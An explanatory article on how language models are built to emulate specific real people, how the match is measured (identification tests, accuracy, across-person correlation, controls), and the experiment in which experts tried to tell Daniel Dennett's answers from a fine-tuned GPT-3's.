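# How faithfully language models can emulate specific people

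## What it means to emulate a specific person

An emulation is a language model set up to respond as a specific real person, called the target, would. People build emulations from the target's own words, such as books, e-mails, chat logs, interview transcripts and questionnaire answers. Social scientists use emulations to forecast how individuals will answer a survey, companies sell them as stand-ins for living and dead people, and some writers on AI safety want to use emulations of researchers to do research. Each of these uses depends on the output matching the target, which can mean several different things.

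Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, distinguish personal agents, which replicate their owner's voice, reasoning and identity in conversation, from personalised agents, which are tools fitted to their owner. Only personal agents are emulations. Software that replies to its owner's friends as the owner would is a personal agent, while software that books an aisle seat because its owner likes aisle seats is a personalised one.

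### How a text predictor comes to speak as someone

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, so that it gives more probability to whatever came next in an enormous body of writing. What comes next depends partly on who is writing, so a model predicts better if it picks up clues about the writer. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can infer from a passage some properties of the person likely to have written it, including beliefs and goals, and that these inferences then shape the continuation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example in *The Persona Selection Model*, where they say that a model needs some internal model of Barack Obama to continue a speech by him.

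Prompting, which means giving the model material in its input, leaves the weights alone and changes the text that the model has to continue. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the effect as a mixture over possible speakers:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next utterance, c is the conversation so far, and z is the speaker, including their character, mood, beliefs and aims. The model in effect draws a speaker who fits the conversation, then something that speaker would say. With little context, the range of possible speakers is wide. Samples of a real person's talk narrow it, and Kang and colleagues report that even short samples have an effect. But the range never shrinks to one person. The output comes from a speaker who fits the material but may differ from the target in ways the material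 doesn't cover.

After the first round of training, developers of chat products train the model further to behave as a helpful assistant with one consistent manner. Kang and colleagues argue that this second round breaks the link between the conversation and the speaker's personality, so that a chat model told to be someone else keeps returning to the assistant's voice. They compared seven open-weight models before and after assistant training, on five collections of conversations. The assistant versions assigned much higher probability to their own output than to real human turns, while the original "base" versions assigned about equal probability to both. The models were fairly small and the test covered human conversation in general, so it doesn't show whether a base model comes closer to any given individual. In practice, people often can't choose a powerful base model anyway. Turchin,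 who built an emulation of himself, reports in *Sideloading* (2024) that such models were mostly inaccessible.

### Ways to build an emulation

Suppose someone wants to emulate Hanne Brouwer, a fictional researcher who studies how to catch language models that deceive their users. She has written thirty papers, a blog and fifteen years of e-mail.

The simplest way to try to emulate a specific person is to prompt a model with "You are Hanne Brouwer". The model can then draw only on what its training text contained about her. That text holds a great deal about a head of state, most of it public image, but it may hold only a few abstracts for Brouwer, and the model fills the gaps with a generic researcher. Names do steer a model, though sometimes only superficially. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to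 the AI alignment problem", and the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title, after the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote a report announcing a full solution. The added name changed the kind of document the model produced, but the text printed in the paper does not contain a solution.

A better prompt includes material about the target. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used transcripts of two-hour interviews, which averaged about 6,500 words each. Such material changes what a model infers. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that is told Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. With little other information, it might infer that he went home to his family. If the prompt also said that he grew up in the Bay Area, the model would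 more likely infer another reason. Turchin includes only the facts that best predict everyday behaviour, such as age and mother tongue, and leaves out details such as the name of an old schoolteacher, because everything in the prompt can affect every answer.

Prompting can carry over facts and opinions, and much of the target's style if the prompt includes sentences they wrote. Descriptions of the target convey less of that style. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) added components one at a time to models that wrote social-media replies, and measured how easily a classifier could tell the replies from human ones. Examples of a user's style consistently made the replies harder to detect, while descriptions of the user had mixed effects or made detection easier.

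Brouwer's e-mail would not fit in most prompts, but retrieval can select the relevant parts. The builder cuts the archive into passages and indexes them by meaning. For each new question, software finds the passages closest to it and adds them to the prompt. Wellyanto and colleagues built such a system for their lead author from 434,085 messages on six platforms. After every new chat message, it fetched 50 passages of 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). A full prompt was about 31,000 tokens, of which 25,000 were old messages and 3,300 an autobiography. The rest was instructions, personality scores, notes on his writing habits and the current state of the chat.

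Retrieval gives the model what the target has said about a subject, often in the original words. It works less well on subjects the target never discussed. If Brouwer's way of approaching a problem shows only in her e-mails about unrelated problems, a search by topic will probably miss those e-mails.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on the target's own text. The model learns whatever recurs across thousands of passages, such as sentence length, punctuation and stock phrases. A view that Brouwer expressed in only one e-mail may have little effect. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *From Persona to Personalization* that every new person needs a new round of training, and that continued training on raw text can erase abilities the model already had. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Individual Turing Test* that adjusting all the weights on one volunteer's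 messages badly degraded the model, so they trained only a small set of added weights.

Guo and colleagues then compared the methods directly, using ten years of the volunteer's private messages and a small, 7-billion-parameter model. Seven friends ranked the model's replies by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. Fine-tuning combined with retrieval beat retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons and fine-tuning alone in 61%. Fine-tuning helped mostly with small talk, while retrieval and a related memory system helped mostly with opinions. Asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned model gave a short, casual reply naming mysteries and science fiction. The retrieval version named *The Lord of the Rings*, in less personal phrasing. The combination replied "Mostly sci-fi, like Interstellar". A stranger could not tell from these replies which taste is the volunteer's, and naming a film makes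 a reply sound informed even if it is wrong.

One volunteer and seven judges are weak evidence for ranking the methods. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* found mixed or adverse effects from fine-tuning, though its classifier distinguished humans from machines, not one person from another. Guo and colleagues' claim that the weights supply style and the retrieved passages supply content is more plausible than the ranking, because it follows from how the two methods work. They also found that word overlap with the volunteer's real replies rose as they added messages going back about eight years, then fell slightly when they added older ones, possibly because the volunteer's habits had changed.

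Other combinations pair two models. In Kang and colleagues' "tandem" design, a base model writes several candidate replies and an assistant model picks one without rewriting it.

### Four senses of "faithful"

Suppose Brouwer's colleagues have several emulations of her, and ask one of them whether the field needs larger benchmarks for deception.

The first emulation comes from fine-tuning a model on Brouwer's e-mail. It sounds like her, answering in clipped sentences with a joke at her own expense, but it gets her views wrong. It recommends larger benchmarks, which she has argued against for six years.

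A second emulation, built with retrieval, finds the person's blog post on the subject, as a good search engine could. It states her position correctly, in tidy paragraphs that she would never write, so it is faithful to her stated views but not to her voice.

Then someone asks about a proposal she has never discussed, paying outsiders to plant deceptive behaviour in models to see whether detection methods find it. The retrieval emulation extrapolates from her dislike of benchmarks and predicts she would object. The real Brouwer likes the idea because the right answer is known in advance when the behaviour is planted. An emulation can therefore get all her published views right and still fail to predict her answer to a new question.

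The last case is harder to spot. A colleague describes a new detector that reads a model's internal activity, and the emulation correctly predicts that Brouwer will be sceptical. But the emulation's reason is the small sample, which any referee might have raised, whereas Brouwer had sketched the simplest deceptive model that would evade the detector. The emulation predicted her answer without reasoning as she does, so it would miss a flaw that only her method could find.

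Reasoning is the hardest of the four to capture, partly because people write down little of it. *Preparing for AI assisted alignment research*, an essay on training data, argues that records of how researchers arrive at their results could be more valuable than the finished papers and posts. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the papers of 217 AI researchers as evidence of how each one thinks, though papers present that thinking in a tidied form and usually leave out the dead ends.

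Real systems can also emulate a person well in one sense and poorly in another. *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark that scores "mindset coherence" and "linguistic expression" separately, found models good at surface style but consistently poor at recalling memories and keeping opinions stable. Turchin estimated that the emulation of himself got 70% of facts about his life right, reached 20% on what he calls "vibe", and came near zero on brilliant new insights. These are one man's estimates, made with 2024 models, and they put facts well ahead of manner, the reverse of the *TwinVoice* pattern. Much of that difference may be due to the file of facts he had written about himself, which was some 300,000 tokens long. People who know the target may also judge manner more strictly than benchmarks score it.

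### Individuals, groups and fictional characters

Chen and colleagues sort the roles language models play into demographic groups, established characters (celebrities and fictional figures), and individuals known through their personal data. These types can overlap. For example, a model that tutors a student as Socrates draws on ancient Greek philosophers as a group, on Socrates himself, and on its exchanges with that student.

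A demographic prompt such as "a Dutch woman of 45 with a doctorate" fits Brouwer and many other people. Kang and colleagues point out that if two runs of the same prompt produce women with opposite politics, the model has made no error, because the description allows both. Such a prompt may still be useful for estimating how opinion divides within a group, but it helps very little in predicting an individual's answers. In the survey study by Park and colleagues, demographic prompts matched 60.4% of people's answers, while giving everyone the most common answer matched 59.3%.

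A fictional character exists only in the text. A new line for Sherlock Holmes can be in or out of character, but there is no Holmes who could contradict it, so plausibility may be enough. Brouwer could contradict her emulation, because she has opinions she never published, changes her mind, and can answer the same questions herself. Its answers can therefore be checked against what she actually thinks. Famous living people fall between these cases, because a model has learned about them largely through their public image, much as it learned about Holmes, but the real person may think something else.

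### Emulating researchers for AI alignment

Fidelity matters to one proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A 2025 forum post, *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky*, named after a prominent alignment researcher, suggests giving researchers' writings to a strong model and "building digital teams of hundreds of virtual alignment researchers". An earlier post, *Project “MIRI as a Service”*, proposed fine-tuning a model on everything that researchers at Yudkowsky's institute and similar groups had written. Hubinger and colleagues defend a broader version of the idea on safety grounds, arguing that a model that predicts the work of humans may be safer than one that predicts the output of another AI, which might itself be unsafe. In *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*, the alignment researcher John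 Wentworth gives the case for the idea, which is that the imitations would do no worse than the researchers themselves and their goals would be about as good. That holds only if the imitations share the researchers' judgment. An emulation with Yudkowsky's voice but an ordinary model's judgment would lead people to trust it more than they should. Resemblance hardly matters when tests can score the work. In a 2026 project at Anthropic, for example, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against public safety benchmarks, and the agents didn't need to resemble anyone. Emulation is more useful for questions that no benchmark covers, where people must rely on a researcher's judgment. But researchers are also hardest to emulate on those questions because, as Wentworth himself objects, useful research has to go beyond what they have already written. One person who replied to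 the Yudkowsky post often asks models to comment on drafts as Yudkowsky would, and finds that the answers lack his "extreme unique insight". A commenter on the earlier post suggested asking the emulation and the researcher the same questions, comparing their answers, and letting the researcher rate the substitute.

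## How the match between a model and a person is measured

Researchers compare a model's answers with those the person it emulates gives to the same questions, and they score the match in different ways. Some ask judges to pick out the person's real words. Others have the model predict the person's answers to survey questions and then score the predictions. The choice of measure matters because a model can look nearly perfect on one and useless on another.

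### Identification tests

In an identification test, judges see the target's real words beside a model's and try to pick the real ones:

identification rate = correct picks / all picks

As the emulation improves, the rate at which judges pick out the person's real answer falls towards chance, which is 1/k when each judge chooses among k options. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), experts on Daniel Dennett picked his real answer out of five options 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

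When a test has few rounds, a success rate near chance is weak evidence that an imitation is good. Wellyanto and colleagues had groups of three acquaintances play a text game in which one imitated another and the third had to say who was who. The third player was right in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%. By an exact binomial test, pure guessing would land at least this far from 15 correct with probability 0.58, so the players may have been guessing. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 73%, so they may also have had real skill. They would have needed at least 21 correct rounds to rule out guessing at the usual 5% threshold.

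### Scoring predicted answers

For multiple-choice questions, the simplest score is exact-match accuracy, the share of predictions that equal the target's answer. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, an earlier version of the interview study described above, used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Random guessing would match 27% of answers. The emulations matched 68.85%, while the participants, asked again two weeks later, matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. Dividing one by the other gives normalised accuracy:

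normalised accuracy = model's accuracy / target's test-retest agreement = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

The division allows for people's inconsistency, but it can make a weak predictor look strong. In the later version of the study, predicting the most common answer scored 59.3%, which becomes roughly 0.73 after the same division. The 0.85 should therefore be compared with 0.73 rather than zero.

On a numerical scale, exact matching is too strict, since a prediction of 71 for an answer of 70 counts as a miss. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, used a measure based on the size of the error:

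accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error / range of the scale)

Digital twins are emulations built from a person's recorded answers and used to predict further ones. In one set of studies that tested them, random answers scored 0.629. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, always choosing the midpoint would score 0.75. Park and colleagues didn't normalise mean absolute error by dividing it by each person's retest error, because the retest error is zero for anyone who answers identically both times.

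### A worked example

Suppose four people answer two questions on a scale from 0 to 100. They answer question A with 80, 90, 70 and 80, and question B with 20, 30, 10 and 20. The item mean, which is the average human answer to one question, is 80 for A and 20 for B.

A predictor that gives everyone 80 on question A and 20 on question B is off by 10 on four of the eight answers and exactly right on the rest. Its mean absolute error is 5, so its accuracy is 95%. If we pool all eight answers, its predictions correlate with them at about 0.97, because answers to A are high and answers to B are low. It gets both of these scores without predicting any differences between people.

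The across-person correlation tests for that. It takes one question at a time and correlates predictions with answers over the people who answered it:

rᵢ = correlation, over people p, of ẑₚᵢ with zₚᵢ

Here zₚᵢ is person p's answer to question i and ẑₚᵢ is the prediction. Peng and colleagues apply the Fisher transformation, ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), to each question's correlation r, average the results over questions, and convert the average back. The predictor that gives 80 and 20 for everyone has no across-person correlation, because its predictions for a question never vary.

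Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, use a related measure that covers all questions at once. They put every answer x on a common scale with the formula 100(x − a)/(b − a), where a and b are the lowest and highest possible answers. They then subtract the human item mean z̄ᵢ from both answers and predictions, and square the correlation between what remains:

de-meaned R² = [correlation, over all pairs, of (zₚᵢ − z̄ᵢ) with (ẑₚᵢ − z̄ᵢ)]²

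Now take a different predictor, which guesses exactly 10 points too low for every person on both questions.

| Predictor | Exact match | Accuracy | Pooled correlation | Across-person correlation | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 for everyone | 50% | 95% | 0.97 | undefined | undefined |
| Each true answer minus 10 | 0% | 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

A predictor that is always 10 points low ranks people perfectly, but it can be less accurate than one that can't tell them apart. Correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall. De-meaned R² also discards the sign of the correlation, so a predictor that ranked everyone backwards could score 100%. A study needs at least one measure of accuracy and one of correlation.

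The pattern in the example can also appear in real data. Peng and colleagues compared models given only demographic facts with models given a person's full survey record. For one outcome, a questionnaire score for lack of control, the full record raised the across-person correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Some papers instead report a profile correlation, which correlates predictions with answers across questions, one person at a time. In the example, predicting 80 and 20 for everyone gives a profile correlation of 1 for all four people. Peng and colleagues note that Park's team reported higher correlations than they did, and point to this difference in method. The two figures measure different things, so a reader can't compare them directly.

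### Person signal, person-by-item signal and noise

A low across-person correlation has two possible causes. The model may know too little about the people, or their answers may vary at random, in which case no model could predict them. Ahn and colleagues separate these by splitting each answer's distance from the item mean into three parts:

deviation from item mean = person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

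The person signal is someone's stable tendency to answer higher or lower than others across questions. The person-by-item signal is the stable part of their answer to a particular question that this general tendency doesn't explain. Noise is whatever changes when the same person answers the same question again.

In the worked example, the second person is 10 points above the mean on both questions, so if the answers are stable, the whole deviation is person signal. If this person had answered 90 to A and 10 to B, their average deviation would be zero, and their deviations on the individual questions would be person-by-item signal. Hanne Brouwer, the fictional researcher from the previous section, may mark every proposal harshly, which is person signal. Her liking for planted deception, despite her dislike of benchmarks, is person-by-item signal. An emulation of her that misses the person-by-item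 signal is of little use, since anyone can learn that she is a harsh marker.

Only repeated answers can separate stable differences between people from random variation in their answers. Ahn and colleagues used a dataset in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. After removing item means, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.612. Under their model, 61.2% of the variance in deviations from those means is stable. This is also the highest de-meaned R² any predictor could reach, so a score of 5% should be compared with 61.2% rather than 100%.

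A person's own earlier answers are not the best possible predictor of their later ones, because the earlier answers also contain noise. The two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.612, so the earlier answers explain about 37% of the variance in the later ones. A model that captured only the stable part of someone's views could in principle predict their next answer better than their last answer does. Normalised accuracy could therefore exceed 1, although 1 is still a useful benchmark.

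### Controls

The most basic control is a predictor that uses no information about the target. For multiple-choice questions, the modal-answer baseline predicts the most common answer for everyone. For numerical scales, the equivalent is the item mean. The average must exclude the target's own answer. In the worked example, leaving each person out in turn lowers the baseline from 95% to 93.3%. Ahn and colleagues ran this control on four datasets, and the item mean was more accurate than the language model on all four.

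The baseline uses other people's answers to the question, which the model doesn't have. That is a good objection to the comparison if the purpose is to forecast a survey nobody has run. It is a weaker one when someone cites the accuracy figure as evidence that the model captures a particular person, because the baseline reaches the same figure without any information about that person.

Peng and colleagues tested the same model with a full personal record of about 128,000 characters, a summary, 14 demographic facts, or no personal data. Because only the personal data changed, any improvement over the model given none must come from that data. The full record improved correlation but did not significantly improve accuracy over the demographic facts.

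Another way to isolate the personal part is to shuffle the predictions, so that each person is scored against predictions made for somebody else. Shuffling keeps the average and spread of the predictions for each question and removes only their link to the individual. Ahn and colleagues shuffled the mega-study's predictions 10,000 times. De-meaned R² was 4.44% before shuffling and at most 0.036% after, so the link was weak but real. With a single target, the equivalent is to check whether Brouwer's emulation agrees with Brouwer more than with her colleagues.

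The test questions must also be new to the model. Earlier studies of digital twins used well-known surveys and experiments, whose results may have been in the training text, so Peng and colleagues included unpublished and newly designed studies. Fine-tuning raises the same problem. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that its developers had fine-tuned on answers from 170 social science studies. Its de-meaned R² was 7.57% on those studies and 0.73% on 40 others. The prompt can also contain answers. In the later version of Park's study, the interviews stated the answer to about one scored question in ten, even though the researchers had removed duplicated questions. Using such an answer is legitimate, but it shows little about how the model would handle a question the target has never discussed.

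Identification tests need judges who know the target, because a stranger can judge only whether a reply sounds human. Guo and colleagues showed their volunteer's replies, alongside simulated ones, to seven friends and five strangers. The strangers chose some of the simulated replies at least as often as the real ones. The friends chose the real replies significantly more often than those of the best simulation.

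Testing human impersonators as well shows how hard the target is to imitate. Fooling a third of the judges is an impressive result for a model if close friends fool a tenth, but a poor one if they fool half. In Wellyanto and colleagues' game, human impersonators succeeded in 13 of 30 rounds, so fooling a friend over ten minutes of text does not require a detailed model of anyone's mind.

### What psychometrics asks of a digital twin

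Psychologists use questionnaire answers to measure underlying characteristics, such as personality traits. A digital twin's score can substitute for a person's score only if it measures the same thing. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) divides this into two requirements. The first, construct representation, is that the processes that produce the answers should be similar in twins and people. The second, nomothetic span, is that twins' scores should relate to other measures as people's scores do. For example, if outgoing people in a sample report higher well-being, the outgoing twins should too.

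On 17 decision tasks, Zhang and Ma's twins reached accuracies of 68% to 72%, depending on the model. Profile correlations were medium to large, but most across-person correlations were below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no better than random simulation. Zhang and Ma also regressed each prediction error on the human answer and found negative slopes throughout: the twins' predictions were too low for people who answered high and too high for people who answered low. Some negative slope is unavoidable because an unusually high answer is partly noise. Predicting the item mean for everyone gives a slope of exactly −1 on any question.

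Other errors suggest that the twins arrived at their answers differently from people, and that a twin can reflect its target's opinions but still answer from the model's own knowledge and habits. One task tests whether an irrelevant number sways people's estimates of the number of countries in Africa. In three of the models, the twins gave the correct figure, 54, at least 93% of the time. In a scenario designed to expose a bias against acting, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but at most 9.4% of twins did in any of the five models for which the paper gives figures.

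Zhang and Ma also tested measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire's items fit together in the same way for twins and people. They drew each questionnaire as a network, with items as points and the associations between them as links, and checked whether the items formed the same clusters and were tied to them equally strongly. On a 44-item personality inventory, the clusters often matched at least partly, but no set of twins matched people in the strength of these ties, and more than half the items differed. On a 60-item inventory, fewer than half the items differed. When invariance fails, a twin and a person can get the same score for openness from different patterns of answers.

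They recommend that researchers state what the twins are for before collecting any data. Researchers should demand more evidence if twins are to replace human measurement than if they only help to explore an idea. They should also report across-person and profile correlations separately, compare rich prompts with reduced ones, and check that the prompt contains no paraphrase of a test question. If twins fail the invariance test, researchers should label the twins' scores as model-generated proxies. For written answers, Zhang and Ma recommend scoring content and style separately. In their English-language test, fuller profiles brought the content of twins' writing closer to people's, but the style stayed recognisably non-human.

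Evaluators of a single emulated researcher can score content and style separately and check for leaked answers, but they can't use invariance testing, which needs hundreds of people.

### Language models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, and few people know the target, so many studies have a language model rate the resemblance instead. These model judges also need testing, and *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this by showing models a two-turn exchange from a novel, script or video and asking who spoke the second turn, usually with four candidates. The best model was right 68.8% of the time, and human participants were right 90.8% of the time. The models date from 2025, and the 68.8% understates how well they do on ordinary dialogue because the researchers kept only cases that another model found difficult.

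Newer judges still have trouble with fine distinctions. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could match replies to personality descriptions. When the wrong description was the direct opposite of the right one, such as low instead of high agreeableness, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 97% of cases. When the wrong description involved a different trait, it succeeded in about 45%. Guessing would succeed in about a third, though the strict scoring counted ties as failures. A single overall rating tends to favour fluent, helpful replies that are out of character, so Li and colleagues had the judge separately assess what the reply tries to do, how it treats the other person, and how it is worded. For one small open model, this raised success on the harder, different-trait cases from 36.5% to 68.2%. These cases are the more relevant test, because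 two researchers in the same field may differ less than two personality traits do.

Some model judges agree well with people. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), ratings by GPT-5.1 correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, who correlated at 0.88 with each other. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that its judge matched a human annotator exactly on 64% of dialogue ratings and came within one point on 94%, on a five-point scale. The second measure is lenient, since a judge that always answered 3 would come within one point of every 2, 3 and 4. The only annotator was one of the paper's authors.

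Both checks concern role-play, where an annotator can work from a description of the character. For an emulation of Brouwer, the judge's agreement with annotators who have never met her would prove little. A more useful check would be to give the judge real replies by Brouwer and her close colleagues and see whether it can tell which are hers.

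## Experts trying to tell Daniel Dennett from a model of him

Daniel Dennett, who died in 2024, was an American philosopher who wrote about consciousness, free will and whether machines can think. In 2022 Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, working with Matthew Crosby, fine-tuned a language model on his writings and asked experts on Dennett to tell its answers from his. Dennett agreed to the project, answered the test questions, and could veto the publication of anything the model wrote.

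### Building the model

The group used GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, which could handle only about 1,500 words of input and output at a time. They first fine-tuned it on Schwitzgebel's blog, The Splintered Mind. *Two Robot-Generated Splintered Mind Posts* (2021) gives two of the results. When given the title "On Trusting Your Sense of Fun", the model opened with "It's been a while since I posted", as a blogger might.

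They also fine-tuned a model on Immanuel Kant's works in English translation, mainly to settle technical choices such as how to divide the text. Strasser explained in Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* that Dennett had an advantage over Kant because the group could ask him what he thought of the answers.

Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) report in *How far can we get in creating a digital replica of a philosopher?* that they trained their first Dennett models on about half of his publications, nearly two million words, using a version of GPT-3 a tenth of the full size. They trained the final, full-sized model on 15 books and 269 articles. They removed headers, footnotes and bibliographies by hand, since a model that had learned to produce these would be easy to tell from Dennett.

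GPT-3 could write at most about 750 words at once, so the researchers cut the text into short passages. They trained one version to produce each passage from an empty prompt and another to produce each passage from the one before it, which should have taught it more about how Dennett develops an argument. The second version did not perform appreciably better, so they trained the full-sized model with empty prompts, going through the text four times. With more passes, the model would have come closer to Dennett's wording, but it might have lost the flexibility it had before. In *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (2022), Schwitzgebel reported that the model was not simply repeating Dennett's sentences.

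Strasser and colleagues judged the better answers from the small models to be nearly as good as a first-year student's essay on Dennett. The full-sized model wrote better, but its answers were inconsistent. When asked four times what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, a philosophers' term for felt experience, it leaned towards yes twice and no twice. Dennett thought the term misleading even for human beings, so a good answer would have objected to it while allowing that a machine could be conscious in principle, but none of the four did both.

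### The test

The researchers asked Dennett ten questions on subjects including God, free will, the self, animal pain and the work of the philosopher David Chalmers. He answered each in a paragraph. They gave the model the same questions in the form of an interview, ending with Dennett's name so that it would continue with an answer.

The Splintered Mind's *Results* (2022) sets out the rules for choosing the model's answers. If Dennett had written 60 words, the researchers cut the model's text at the first full stop after it reached 55. They discarded any answer that ended sooner or contained the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett", which removed about a third of the output. They used the first four remaining answers, regardless of quality, and made quotation marks and dashes uniform so that nobody could identify Dennett's answer by its typography. Schwitzgebel later found that he had cut three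 of the 40 answers at the wrong place. The errors affected the hardest question and two of the easiest, and he judged that dropping all three questions would not materially change the results.

Dennett and Strasser nominated the 25 experts. Another 302 people came through the blog; 57% of them reported a graduate degree in philosophy, and 64% had read more than 100 pages of Dennett. The remaining 98 were college graduates from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research.

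| Group | Task | Average score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 experts | Pick Dennett's answer from five | 5.1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 302 blog readers | Pick Dennett's answer from five | 4.8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 98 Prolific participants | Pick the human philosopher's answer from five | 1.2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Schwitzgebel and Strasser had predicted that the experts would get at least 80% right. Only one expert got nine of the ten right, none got all ten, and most got between three and eight. The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how much each answer resembled something Dennett might say. His own answers averaged 3.5 and the model's 2.3.

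The researchers gave the Prolific participants a different task, telling them that one answer came from "a well known philosopher" and the others from a program trained on his works, and offering a dollar to anyone who got at least three right. Most of them probably hadn't read Dennett, so their score shows only that educated people could hardly tell GPT-3's philosophy from a human's.

The experts' 51% depends partly on how many model answers they had to reject. Suppose that Dennett's answer was w times as likely to attract an expert as any one of the model's. Then:

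w / (w + 4) = 0.51, so w ≈ 4.2

If the same experts had to choose between Dennett's answer and a single answer from the model, they would pick Dennett's with probability w / (w + 1), or about 81%. This conversion is rough because the model's answers varied a lot in quality, but it suggests that a typical one was not hard to spot. Much of the difficulty came from having four of them, since one unusually good answer was enough to mislead the experts. A reader of the blog suggested that if someone had picked out the best quarter of the model's output beforehand, the experts might have done barely better than chance. Schwitzgebel agreed that their score would have fallen, but doubted it would have fallen that far.

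The share of experts who were right ranged from 20% on the hardest question to 80% on the easiest, so a different set of ten questions could have given a noticeably different average.

### Two answers that beat Dennett's

On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's. The harder of these asked whether we could ever build a robot with beliefs, and whether a chess computer's beliefs differ in some important way from a person's. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they cannot act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Five of the 25 experts picked his answer, the number expected from guessing. Eleven chose a model answer that said "some of the robots we've built already do" have beliefs and cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Eight chose another that treated a computer's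 internal representations as a kind of fiction, and one chose a third.

This was also one of the questions with a cutting error. The answer that eight experts chose was longer than the rules allowed, but the more popular answer, about Brooks, was not affected.

The other question was whether human beings have free will. Dennett told the questioner that asking for reasons already showed that he had it, and added that if he lost that freedom, "We'd have to institutionalize you." Eleven experts instead chose an answer from the model that called the question "huge and complex" and distinguished several kinds of freedom, including the absence of physical constraint. Compatibilists, who think free will can exist in a world governed by cause and effect, often begin with that distinction. Dennett was a well-known compatibilist, so the model's bland answer was a safe guess for anyone who knew roughly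 where he stood. Schwitzgebel thought Dennett's answer was cleverer and tighter.

A correct choice in this test doesn't always mean that the judge recognised Dennett's view. In another answer about free will, the model wrote that Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves* would appear next year, though it had come out in 2003. Anyone who knew that could rule the answer out without considering its claims about freedom. Readers of the blog described other shortcuts. One scored eight out of ten, partly by rejecting every answer containing "I think". Another noticed that Dennett used first names for people he knew, while the model used surnames. One reader took the line about institutionalizing people for a digression by GPT-3, while another used lines like it to find the right answer to both questions.

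### Would the experts have caught a wrong view?

On the robot question, 20 of the 25 experts chose an answer that Dennett had not given, and the most popular answer was roughly the opposite of what he had written.

The experts had a good reason for their choice. In the 1970s and 1980s Dennett had argued that something has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them is the best way to predict its behaviour. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. His examples included chess computers, and he also liked to mention Brooks's robots. Schwitzgebel later wrote in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025) that the model, nicknamed DigiDan by the group, was arguably truer to Dennett's views than Dennett was. Dennett had become much more sceptical about AI by the end of his career, but only a small part of his published work expressed this scepticism.

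It is hard to say how wrong the experts were. Dennett told Schwitzgebel he wished he had added a sentence to his reply, because he still thought chess computers were agents of a very limited sort, whose moves we can predict by treating them as having beliefs. That sentence would have moved his answer closer to the one the experts preferred. A short reply written on one day is an imperfect record of what someone thinks, so a model's answer can differ more from the reply than from the person's actual views.

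Still, the experts were limited as judges because they knew Dennett mostly through the same books and articles that the model had learned from. If his views had changed since he wrote them, the model and the experts would tend to make the same mistake, and the experts' approval would be little evidence that the model was right. Before reporting the results in full, Strasser and colleagues had warned that a model might seem "even to experts" to represent Dennett's views without doing so. The danger is greater with a researcher whose published work lags a year or two behind their thinking.

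Aaron Zimmerman, responding to Schwitzgebel's 2025 post, suggested that Dennett had changed his mind by thinking further, and that a model would have to question itself to do the same. Another reader proposed a simpler remedy, which was to give recent writings more weight in training. Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible, but pointed out that relying heavily on a small body of text can make a model's output strange or unstable. Weighting also helps only after the person has written down the new view. Models of whole groups have the same difficulty. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), which studies models that impersonate surveyed populations such as physicists, calls their outputs "primarily retrospective".

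The model's low average rating shows that the experts rejected much of what it wrote. But they could have rejected an answer for being dull, confused or out of date, or for getting Dennett's view wrong, and a forced choice doesn't record the reason. A more direct test would reverse the conclusions in Dennett's own paragraphs, keep the jokes, and count how many experts object. It would also present his real views in flat prose. If experts preferred the witty paragraphs with the wrong conclusions, the original result would mostly reflect style.

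### What the authors, Dennett and the critics said

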